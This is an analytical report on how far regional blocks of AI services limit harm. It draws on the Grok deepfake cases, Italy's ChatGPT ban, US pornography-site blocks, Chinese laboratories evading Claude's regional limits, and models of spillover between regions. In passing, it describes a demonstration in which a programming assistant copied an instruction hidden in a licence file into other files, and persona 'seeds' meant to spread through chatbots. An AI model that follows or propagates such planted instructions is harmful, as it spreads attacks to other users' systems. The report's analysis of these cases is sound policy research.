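The case was still open in October, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

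By October, the company, now called SpaceXAI, had also blocked people with British IP addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography through standalone Grok's image tools. This geoblock is meant to protect British children from pornography. It would not stop someone abroad from making a sexual image of a person in Britain and posting it on another service.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including whether it submitted a risk report before deploying them. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Act did not then cover Grok's own website and app, so pressure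 on X could leave the same capabilities available there.

That investigation still had no outcome on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. A decision along those lines would make it harder for a platform to leave a connected chatbot out of its risk assessments.

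California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law. No outcome appears to be public.

In the first week of December, the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help more than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The ban has the same territorial limit as the rest of the AI Act, so users outside the EU could presumably still make such pictures of people who live in the EU.

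## How many users get round a regional block?

A geoblock can also fail inside the region it covers, because some people there keep using the service. The leak rate is the share of the region's original use that continues despite the block. If people in Ireland spent 10,000 hours a week on Kestrel before a block and 2,000 hours a week during it, the leak rate would be 20%. No published study appears to have measured this for an AI system. The closest measurement comes from American pornography sites, where people still spent almost half as much time on the largest blocked site as before the block.

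### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of personal data for ChatGPT. According to the lawyers Liguori and Foco, an urgent investigation followed wide media coverage and a breach involving users' personal data and chat queries. The Garante found no legal basis for the mass collection of training data. According to iubenda, a company that sells privacy-compliance software, OpenAI had to report within 20 days what it had done about the order or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

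On 31 March, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy, although he thought the company was following all privacy laws. Users with Italian IP addresses saw a notice that OpenAI had disabled the service "at the request of the Italian Garante", according to ISACA, an association of IT auditors. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, on 28 April, saying it had met the regulator's conditions (Fortune (2023)).

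In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University, used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to look for effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy, which removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

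The main measure was whether a user published a release, a version of a program that is ready for other people to install. On the Monday and Tuesday after the block began, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish one on a given day than expected from the comparison, a fall of about half from the average of 2.4%. The difference disappeared over the next three business days. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear change at any point, and neither group showed a clear change on broader measures of activity.

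Kreitmeir and Raschky then asked whether Italians were trying to get round the block. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it, an approach called synthetic control. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate on a 0-to-100 index. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. The number of Italians using one type of Tor connection rose by about 9%, but the number using the more common type hardly changed.

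They concluded from this that programmers had lost a couple of days to finding a way round the block and then gone back to work as before. That may be right, and the rise in searches is good evidence that people tried to adapt, but it doesn't show what share of users got round the block. The index counts searches, so it includes people who looked for a VPN and gave up, and leaves out people who already had one. Some of the extra Tor users may never have opened ChatGPT. Above all, there is no figure for how much Italians used ChatGPT before or during the block, so the same jump in searches could have come from a small minority of its Italian users or from most of them.

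Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain to the comparison and studied more than 36,000 users over four working days before and after the block. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). The 50% fall in releases is no longer among the main results, so it should not be quoted as the effect of the block.

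The 2024 version also calls the evidence of circumvention "tentative" and notes that it lacks daily data on actual VPN use. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and some may have recovered by switching to it. Many organisations forbid VPNs on work devices, which would have made evasion harder in the office than at home. Both versions support the conclusion that the block disrupted some people's work for a few days and sent others looking for a way round it, but how many found one is unknown.

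### What happened when Pornhub blocked whole states

The best data on evasion concern pornography websites rather than AI systems. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring these sites to check that visitors are adults. In most of those states, Pornhub, the largest such site, instead blocked every visitor whose IP address appeared to be there. This geoblock resembles OpenAI's in Italy more closely than an age check would.

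*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses data from 2022 to 2024 on about 550,000 US internet users in a panel run by the measurement company Comscore. It compares states where Pornhub was blocked with states where it was still available. Comscore knows where each device's owner lives and records visits even when the person uses a VPN, so the study could detect people who kept using the site after it was blocked in their state.

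Four to eight weeks after the block, time spent on Pornhub had fallen by 54%. The remaining 46% is a leak rate, which Brown and colleagues attribute mainly to VPNs. They also worked out what happened to the time people used to spend on all the restricted sites among the 25 most popular, including some that stayed open to visitors who proved their age.

| What happened to time on restricted sites | Share | What it would mean for Kestrel |
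|---|---|---|
| It continued on the restricted sites | 59% | Irish users reach Kestrel anyway |
| It moved to sites with no restriction | 21% | They ask another chatbot |
| People stopped spending it on such sites | 21% | They stop asking chatbots |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. For a geoblock, 46% is probably a better guide than 59%, which counts anyone who legally proved their age as having evaded the restriction. Brown and colleagues expect there were few such people, but by their own numbers, more than three quarters of the time spent on restricted sites other than Pornhub continued, which seems too high for evasion alone to explain. Even 46% may be a little too high, since the sample includes Louisiana, where Pornhub checked ages and stayed open.

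Other features of the panel could make the estimate too high or too low. It excludes minors and private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, although Pornhub gets most of its visits from phones. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to give up pornography than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs.

Brown and colleagues also found that sites that ignored the laws altogether had accounted for 49% of the time spent on the top 25 sites, which is why total time on the top 25 fell by only about 10%. A regulator who looked only at Pornhub's figures would have overestimated the laws' effect by a factor of five.

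Studies based on Google searches show a similar pattern but can't replace these measurements. Ross, Vinals Musquera, Sanderson and their co-authors found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the main site that didn't comply had risen by 48%, and searches for VPNs by 24%. According to CCStartup, George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, found that VPN searches rose by 47% in the week Pornhub left a state and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

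Search figures are a poor guide to how much use continues after a block. VPN searches rose by a quarter or a half, while in the Comscore data almost half of the time spent on Pornhub continued. The rise in searches could not have predicted that share, because a person may search for a VPN once and then use it for months. For the same reason, the 52-point jump in Italy can't be used to work out how much use continued there.

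### Evading a block and switching to another service

People who evade a block still use the faulty system, while people who switch face the substitute's faults. This difference can determine whether a block reduces harm. If harm is proportional to the time people spend, and an hour on the substitute does *r* times as much harm as an hour on the original, then with the shares in the table the remaining harm is 0.59 + 0.21*r* times the original harm.

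If Kestrel's bad medical advice comes from a faulty leaflet that no other chatbot uses, *r* is close to zero for that fault and 59% of the harm remains. If every chatbot gives equally bad advice, *r* is 1 and 80% remains. If people turn to a substitute that is twice as harmful, the total is 101%, slightly more than before the block. Trajano warned of this last possibility when discussing the national blocks on Grok. The shares for a chatbot could be very different from those for pornography. The company would need to know all three to judge its block, and its own traffic logs would at best show the first.

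### Chinese laboratories and Claude

A company that wants to build a competing AI model has much more reason to evade a block than an ordinary website user does. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than 50% owned by entities in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate (RTÉ). These are standing restrictions rather than a response to one incident, but they show how well a regional limit holds against organisations with money and staff.

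Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, accuses seven laboratories based in China of covertly using Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This is a normal technique when a company applies it to its own models, but Anthropic says these laboratories did it without permission, at industrial scale and through fraudulent accounts.

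The table gives the main totals, all of which are Anthropic's own counts. The earliest comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The first figure for Alibaba comes from a June letter to two US senators, which Kundu describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The figures for Moonshot AI and DeepSeek appear in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

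| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

The two Alibaba totals overlap by about five weeks. If both are right, the company averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and at least 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July. Either Alibaba greatly increased its use after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba. Neither suggests that the regional limit was working well. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

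Some people may have reached Claude without trying to get round a regional block. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as if they came from its model Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests, sent through 5,380 accounts over ten days.

On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused several Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. The Chinese government rejected these accusations, which were similar to Anthropic's, a day before Anthropic published its report. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that the Commerce Ministry called them a pretext for an industrial monopoly. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, also quote the ministry as saying that distillation is a neutral method that developers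 everywhere use, including American ones. This leaves open whether the laboratories got round Anthropic's regional limits. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, and AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* says that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond.

Anthropic's large totals aren't a leak rate either, because Anthropic never offered Claude in China and so there was no original use to compare them with. The totals also include only what Anthropic detected and attributed, so they are a minimum if its attributions are correct.

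### The account closures of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, people in Hong Kong began to complain on social media that Anthropic had closed their accounts. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that Anthropic had announced no new policy on VPNs and that the number of closures was unknown. In its emails, Anthropic mentioned "suspicious signals" and a breach of its rules.

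Many of those affected seem to have been ordinary paying customers. Inc. Russia reports that in Russia they included subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, some of whom had used Claude for more than a year. Kommersant's *Claude выпутывается из VPN* says that users' appeals seldom succeed. Reports conflict on how many people in Russia were affected. Inc. Russia describes mass closures and an earlier wave in May that cut off several hundred people, while CNews found no flood of Russian complaints in early October.

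The closures continued into November, when a revised policy took effect that ties access to a user's location and a company's ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes uneven results from the accompanying identity checks. One user said Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport and later revoked access, while others with Chinese passports kept their accounts. Anthropic had still published no total by 12 November, so it's impossible to tell how far the leak rate fell.

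Enforcement of this kind probably also changes which users remain. The most cautious users leave first, voluntarily. In June, JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools its Hong Kong staff could use, after adopting a strict reading of Anthropic's terms (SQ Magazine, citing the Financial Times). Individuals with one account go next, losing their access and often their work in progress when Anthropic closes it. An organisation with thousands of accounts can lose most of them and carry on. A company that measures success by the number of accounts it closes could therefore be removing mainly the users it was least worried about.

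### What the leak rate depends on

The cases suggest that four things affect how many users get round a block, though no study has varied them one at a time. One is motivation. Anthropic says Alibaba replaced thousands of banned accounts because Claude's answers were valuable to it. A patient in Cork who occasionally asks Kestrel about her tablets would probably not try to get round a block.

People are less likely to evade a block when they can easily switch to a good substitute. Italian programmers who had Copilot had less need of ChatGPT, and some Russians who lost Claude turned to domestic services. Others, according to Inc. Russia, subscribed to OpenAI, which doesn't serve Russia either, so they were evading a different block. Close substitutes therefore lower the leak rate of the blocked service but don't necessarily reduce the harm.

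Enforcement also affects how many users get round a block. Pornhub checked only where a connection appeared to come from, and visitors who evaded the block risked little, whereas someone who has paid for Claude and built up a year of work in an account has more to lose. But stricter checks also shut out more people who are entitled to use the service, as with the combined signals described earlier, and Anthropic has had to strengthen its checks repeatedly. In July, *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) described how the company tightened them again after learning that Chinese businesses such as Ant Financial were also using Claude.

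In both Italy and the American states, most of the adjustment to a block seems to have happened within about a week, although people have more reason to get round a block that lasts for months than one they expect to end within days. VPN searches in Italy peaked on the first working day, and time on Pornhub changed little after the first week of a block. A company that needs only two or three days to repair a fault might therefore face less evasion than the 46% measured after a month or two, but that difference may be gone by the second week.

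Even a very low leak rate is reassuring only if the people who evade the block are much like those who don't. Suppose that 1% of a service's users cause 80% of the harm, and that 90% of them evade a block, compared with 5% of everyone else. If all users use the service equally, the leak rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, but the share of harm that remains is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%.

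These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's September report contains cases of the same kind. A studio in China, where Claude is unavailable, used it to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States. At least 25,000 people talked to the profiles in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few involved work on subjects such as toxins that could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic doesn't regard them as evidence of an imminent biological threat. The 35 projects are too small a share of Claude's use to noticeably affect a leak rate, but the people behind them are among the users a regional limit most needs to stop.

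## How much harm crosses from regions where the system still runs?

Suppose Kestrel's company blocks Ireland and nobody there gets around the block. Kestrel can still harm people in Ireland, because users in New Zealand can make fake pictures of them, post its bad medical advice where they will read it, or start a chain of messages that reaches them. This spillover depends largely on the cross-region share, which is the fraction of what people in one region see or receive that comes from users in another. Nobody appears to have measured this share for the outputs of an AI system. Studies of social networks suggest rough values, and simple models show how much the share affects the spillover.

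### Why simple comparisons mislead

The company could compare the number of harmful incidents in Ireland before and after the block, but the difference would include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as X's other restrictions in the Grok case. Comparing Ireland with a similar place that had no block, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did for Italy, solves this problem only if the block didn't affect that place, and spillover means it did.

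If Irish users had been making some of the fake pictures that harmed New Zealanders, the Irish block would have reduced harm in both countries. Subtracting New Zealand's improvement from Ireland's would then make the block look less effective than it was.

Spillover can also make a comparison exaggerate a policy's effect. *Policy effect evaluation under counterfactual neighborhood interventions in the presence of spillover* (2023) discusses Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks. If shoppers drive over the city line to avoid the tax, sales rise in the suburbs, and a comparison with the suburbs exaggerates what the tax achieved. Researchers often choose neighbouring places for comparison because the people there are similar to those under the policy, but they are also the people the policy is most likely to affect indirectly.

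Trials within a single network have a similar problem. In *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Trencséni (2023) simulated a social network of 500,000 people, each with about 50 contacts, who post more when their contacts do. A random 2% of them received a push that would have raised posting by 5% if given to everyone. Their posting rose by only 2.6%, because most of their contacts didn't receive it. Posting by everyone else rose by 0.05%. Comparing the two groups would have shown about half the effect of a full rollout.

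Choosing people who were connected to one another reduced the underestimate. Enlarging the trial would not have reduced it, because the size of the underestimate did not depend on how many people received the push. A company that tests a restriction on randomly chosen users could also underestimate its effect and conclude that the restriction is hardly worth having.

### Local and global interventions

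In most trials of social media, participants give it up for one to three weeks while their friends keep using it. Critics of the idea that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health point out that these trials find only small benefits. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) replies that the trials measure a local intervention, which changes one person's behaviour, while the dispute is about a global one, the adoption of social media by nearly all teenagers.

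The difference can be written down exactly. Let *Y*(self, others) be a person's level of depression, given what that person does and what everyone else does. In a simplified version of Felton's notation, the two effects, averaged over the population, are:

- Local effect = *Y*(quits, others use) − *Y*(uses, others use)
- Global effect = *Y*(quits, others quit) − *Y*(uses, others use)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves *Y*(quits, others quit) − *Y*(quits, others use), the further change that people who have already quit experience when everyone else quits too. Felton compares it to second-hand smoke. A tenant who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers still breathes the smoke from the other flats.

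Felton describes four ways other people's use could affect someone who has quit. Friends may show her posts. Their anxiety or low mood may spread to her. She may have less of a social life if her friends mostly meet online. And institutions may adapt. For instance, news outlets may publish more negative stories because people share those more.

At least the first two could apply to a chatbot. An Irish patient who can't open Kestrel may still hear its advice from a cousin in Auckland, and someone whose friend has become deluded after long conversations with a chatbot may adopt some of the friend's beliefs.

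A national geoblock in Ireland changes nearly everyone's use at once around a teenager whose friends all live there, but if half her friends live in London, much of the use around her continues. If other people's use does harm, blocking a country will therefore show more benefit per person than suspending a few accounts, but less than withdrawing the system everywhere.

There is little direct evidence of how large the difference is. Felton cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that assigned whole groups to quit social media together. The trial suggests that larger interventions have larger effects per person, but only about a third of the participants' fellow group members deactivated their accounts.

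### Why experimenters assign whole regions

Dating and job services face this problem whenever they test a new recommendation system, because their users compete for the same partners or shifts. Two Japanese experiments in early 2026 dealt with it by changing the system for everyone in one region and leaving it unchanged in another.

The first took place on the dating service CoupLink. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, did not assign individual users at random because users with the new recommendations might send likes to people whom users with the old recommendations would otherwise have seen, which would change the results for both groups. Instead, from 13 to 26 January, CoupLink gave the new system to everyone in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the old one in Kansai and Tokai, which include Osaka and Nagoya.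 Only 0.003% of users switched areas during the study.

That figure is reassuring for a dating service, which mostly recommends people who live near each other. It would be much less reassuring for a social network, because it counts people who moved between regions and leaves out messages sent between them. Even if almost nobody moved between Ireland and New Zealand during a block, a large share of the posts people read in one country could still come from the other.

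Much of the same team ran the second experiment on the job platform Timee, in two prefectures that share a border. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Timee changed its recommendations in Aomori from 12 January to 11 February and left them unchanged in Iwate. Timee applied the new system according to where the user was at the time. Dividing the area into smaller districts would have put more people near a boundary, where they could see the same job under either system depending on where they were when they searched.

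The researchers describe their design, which uses whole prefectures, as reducing interference but not eliminating it. They expected little to remain, because mountains and poor transport links limit commuting between Aomori and Iwate, and Timee's data showed little activity along the border.

When whole regions are assigned and there is only one on each side, it is hard to separate the effect of the new system from that of a local event, such as a week of heavy snow in Aomori. After Timee introduced its new system, there were about nine more matches a day than expected from the comparison, but both research teams warn against relying on the usual measures of statistical uncertainty. A company that blocks one country has the same problem, and it has usually chosen that country because something unusual was happening there.

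Researchers can learn more by measuring how much contact people outside the region had with people inside it. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) does this for Brazil's ban on X, which the country's Supreme Court ordered on 30 August 2024. The study covers 239,917 users outside Brazil, from 14 days before the decision to 30 days after it, and groups them by how many Brazilians they were connected to. If the ban caused people abroad to leave X, those with many Brazilian contacts should have been more likely to leave than those with few. Kestrel's company could compare New Zealanders with many and few Irish contacts in the same way, if it had data on who knew whom.

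### A model for outputs that people share

In a hypothetical world with two equal regions, A and B, people in each region receive one unit of harm a week from outputs such as fake pictures. A share *c* of that harm, the cross-region share, comes from users in the other region, and 1 − *c* comes from users in the same region.

The company now blocks A. With a leak rate of *l*, users in A still produce a share *l* of what they produced before, while users in B carry on as usual. People in A therefore receive (1 − *c*)*l* from home and *c* from B, so the harm they receive falls by:

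1 − [(1 − *c*)*l* + *c*] = (1 − *l*)(1 − *c*)

People in B still receive 1 − *c* from their own region, but the harm they receive from A falls from *c* to *cl*. The total harm they receive therefore falls by *c*(1 − *l*).

The table applies these formulas to a leak rate of 20%. The values are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

| Cross-region share, *c* | Fall in harm in A | Fall in harm in B | Difference between A and B |
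|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| 0.1 | 72% | 8% | 64 points |
| 0.4 | 48% | 32% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

A researcher who used B as the comparison would report the last column as the effect of the block. With a cross-region share of 0.4, they would report an effect of 16 percentage points, although the block had reduced harm in A by 48%. With a share of 0.5, they would find no effect, although harm had fallen by 40% in both regions.

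Total harm across the two regions falls by 40% in every row, because the block removes 80% of the outputs from a region that makes half of them. The cross-region share changes only how that reduction is split between the regions. A worldwide block with the same leak rate would reduce harm by 80% in both.

In the model, with a cross-region share of 0.4, stopping all evasion would reduce harm in A by 60% instead of 48%. Stricter checks on users in A could not reduce it further, because the remaining harm comes from B.

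The model assumes that harm is proportional to the number of outputs people receive, that users in B do not make more outputs in response to the block, and that people who evade the block are typical users. It leaves out pictures posted before the block. The results would also change if the regions differed in size. If A were a small country, blocking it would make little difference to people in B, even if most of A's outputs ended up in B.

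### How much contact there is between countries

Several studies have measured something close to the cross-region share, but they counted different things.

| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2011 | Friendships between people in different countries | 15.8% |
| TikTok test accounts, winter 2025–26 | Videos in one country's collection that repeated another's | About 22% |
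| YouTube's Trending lists, 2022–25 | Videos that trended in at least two countries | About 26% |
| Canadian YouTube channels | Watch time from outside Canada | Over 90% |

The Facebook figure comes from *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011), which assigned users to countries by the IP address of their latest login and found that 84.2% of friendships were within one country. If the same share of the harmful pictures people received came from within their own country, a block with a 20% leak rate would reduce harm in the blocked region by about 67%. The actual share may differ, because two friends may never send each other anything and modern feeds show people many posts by strangers.

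Cross-border friendships were also concentrated among certain countries, such as Denmark, Sweden and Norway. Kestrel's company can therefore learn little about traffic between Ireland and New Zealand from the average for the whole network. An Irish block would probably leak far more through Britain than through New Zealand.

TikTok is closer to the kind of feed most people now use. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, set up 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden and recorded what TikTok recommended when the accounts only scrolled. The three national collections contained 18,108 videos, of which 14,093 were distinct, so about 22% were repeats.

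The languages of the videos suggest that the share from abroad was much higher than the share of repeats, since a video from Texas that appeared only in the Italian feed would not count as a repeat. Only 10.5–20.6% of the videos were in the country's own language, while 30–48% were in English. Language is an imperfect guide, because an Italian may post in English or post a dance with no words. The accounts were also new, and a real user's feed may become more local as TikTok adapts to what they watch.

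The same data can give very different estimates of how much crosses borders, depending on how researchers count. *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)* (Goncalves and Ng, 2025) records the videos that YouTube listed as trending in each of 104 countries. Of 726,627 videos, 187,742 (26%) trended in two or more countries. But those that did, such as a new song or a games trailer, often reached many countries, so the average video trended in 2.26 of them. If each video has one home country, at least 1.26 of those 2.26 appearances, or 56%, were abroad. More than half of the entries on an average country's list could therefore have been foreign, even though most videos trended in only one country.

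The last row of the table measures exports. According to Google's *From Canada to the world*, viewers outside Canada account for more than 90% of watch time on Canadian channels. Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) gives a similar figure of over 70% for Britain, Spain and Nigeria. The Canadian figure suggests that blocking a video tool in Canada would mainly protect viewers elsewhere. Exports would equal imports if the world were two equal regions, but it isn't, so the figure doesn't show how many foreign videos Canadians would still see.

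The right value probably depends on the harm. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate usually sends it to people who know her, so the share for friendships may be a reasonable starting point. Fake pictures of a film star or false medical advice in a popular video can spread as widely as a trending song, and a geoblock would protect people much less in those cases.

### Posts that X hid in single countries

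A platform can reduce the harm that enters a blocked region by hiding an output from viewers there, wherever its maker lives. X does this with posts that it "withholds" in a country after a legal request. *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine* (2023) counts 56,512 withheld tweets across 33 countries, about 0.22% of its collection. A large share of the tweets withheld in India came from Pakistan, so a block on authors in India would not have hidden them.

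Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025), in *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, studied 197 accounts after X withheld all their posts in at least one country. In the following 30 days, typical daily retweets fell from 24 to 18 and likes from 20 to 15, while a comparison group showed no significant fall. The accounts' daily follower gains fell from about 140 to 15. Most of the existing audience therefore kept responding, but few new people joined it.

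Çetinkaya and Elmas did not have each reader's location, so the remaining 75% of likes and retweets does not measure leakage. Some of these readers may have been abroad, where the posts were still visible, and others may have evaded the restriction at home.

The same researchers studied 38 Russian accounts that X withheld throughout the EU and Britain in March 2022. Accounts aimed at European readers generally grew more slowly afterwards, but some with audiences elsewhere, including Sputnik's Serbian account, kept gaining followers. Overall, the change in growth was not statistically significant. Withholding the accounts' posts in Europe could limit what Europeans saw without much reducing the accounts' reach elsewhere.

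The EU's wider ban on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik also affected people who had not been following them. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) analysed 775,616 English-language tweets about the war and scored how closely each resembled the Russian or the Ukrainian government's language. It compared five EU countries with Britain and Switzerland, which had not yet banned the outlets. Pro-Russian slant fell by 63.1% from its earlier average among users who had previously replied to or retweeted the outlets, and by 17.3% among everyone else. The second drop is evidence of spillover inside the blocked region, since these users had not interacted with the outlets and probably saw their material through other people.

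The larger effect, among users who had interacted with the outlets, was gone within two weeks as slant returned to its previous level, perhaps partly because other accounts kept posting similar material. The most active of these accounts seemed unaffected by the ban, and a very small group at the top may even have posted more.

The comparison may also have understated the ban's effect. People in Dublin and London read many of the same English-language tweets, so the ban may have lowered slant in Britain as well. The comparison had to end in the third week, when Britain introduced its own ban. A study of a geoblock on an AI system may lose its comparison in the same way if neighbouring governments quickly copy the measure.

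### A model for harm that reproduces itself

In the first model, an output causes no further cases. If each case can cause more, the amount of harm that crosses depends mainly on whether the chain can keep going in the region without a block.

Suppose again that there are two equal regions, A and B. A case might be an email assistant that follows a hidden instruction and forwards it. Each case causes *R* new ones on average, of which a share *c* are in the other region. The company blocks the system completely in A, so no new cases can start there. Each case in B still causes *R*(1 − *c*) new cases in B, so the spread ends everywhere only if *R*(1 − *c*) is below 1.

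The table starts with 100 cases in B at the time of the block. A generation is the time it takes one set of cases to cause the next. These numbers are also illustrative.

| *R* | *c* | New cases in B per case | What happens in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.945 | Spread dies out after about 1,800 cases in total |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 | About 2,000 new cases in the tenth generation, and rising |
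| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Spread dies out after about 1,000 cases in total |

In the second row, the block slows the spread but doesn't stop it. Without the block, the two regions would have had about 5,800 new cases in the tenth generation. If the company then reopened A, each case in B would cause another 0.15 cases in A, so the 2,000 cases in B would immediately cause about 300 in A.

More contact between regions helps end this kind of spread, although it weakened the protection in the first model. A chain in B loses any copies that go to a region where nothing can receive them. A perfect block in A succeeds only if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*, which is about 5% when *R* is 1.05 and 33% when *R* is 1.5.

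A modest leak changes surprisingly little. Suppose that 20% of attempted cases in A succeed because some people there still use the system. The long-run growth factor *x* is then the larger solution of:

*x*² − *R*(1 − *c*)(1 + *l*)*x* + *R*²*l*(1 − 2*c*) = 0

With *R* = 1.05, *c* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.2, *x* is 0.948, compared with 0.945 under a perfect block. The spread still dies out, because most chains depend on the region where everyone has access. A leak of this size changes the outcome only if *x* is already close to the threshold.

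The size of the blocked region matters much more. Friendships cluster by country, but AI agents may have no reason to deal mainly with agents in the same country. If they mix at random and the blocked country has 1% of them, the block reduces *R* by only 1%. Blocking Ireland alone would then stop the spread only if *R* had been barely above 1.

In the model, every case causes the same average number of others, nobody becomes immune and nobody repairs the system. Real chains are more irregular. One message to a very large mailing list could cause thousands of cases, while most messages cause none.

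### Personas and instructions that spread

Some reported behaviour could spread like this, but none of the reports gives a value for *R*. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected public posts by people who believed that a distinct persona had emerged in their conversations with a chatbot, most often GPT-4o. Some of them published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Anyone who could read a post could copy its prompt, whatever country it was posted from. The posts are evidence that people tried to pass the personas on, but they don't show how many readers used the prompts or how many of those readers came to harm.

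Instructions can also pass between AI systems without anyone meaning to share them. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this in a test on programming assistants, described in *Prompts Gone Viral* (2025). Its researchers hid an instruction in a project's licence file, and an assistant that read the file copied the instruction into other files. Another programmer's assistant could copy it further if it later read one of those files.

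A geoblock would affect the two kinds of spread differently. A person has to choose to try a seed and may first have to get around the block, whereas a programming assistant acts whenever it reads an infected file, perhaps many times a day. Blocking the assistant in Ireland would stop copies there from running the instruction. But programmers routinely use code from other countries, so infected files would continue to arrive from New Zealand and could affect any other assistant that followed the same instruction.

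### The comparison with travel limits

Epidemiologists have studied regional limits on self-reproducing harm much more thoroughly. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020), Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues fitted a model to reported cases and estimated that closing off Wuhan on 23 January 2020 delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already reached many other cities. It had a larger effect abroad, reducing imported cases by nearly 80% until mid-February. Even a lasting 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would have made only a modest difference unless people also reduced transmission within their communities by at least half.

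Exponential growth helps to explain why such a large cut in imports delays an outbreak so little. If cases double at a steady rate, starting with a fifth as many sets the outbreak back by about 2.3 doublings. That is less than 12 days for a disease whose cases double every five days, and less than two and a half hours for an instruction whose copies double every hour among automated agents.

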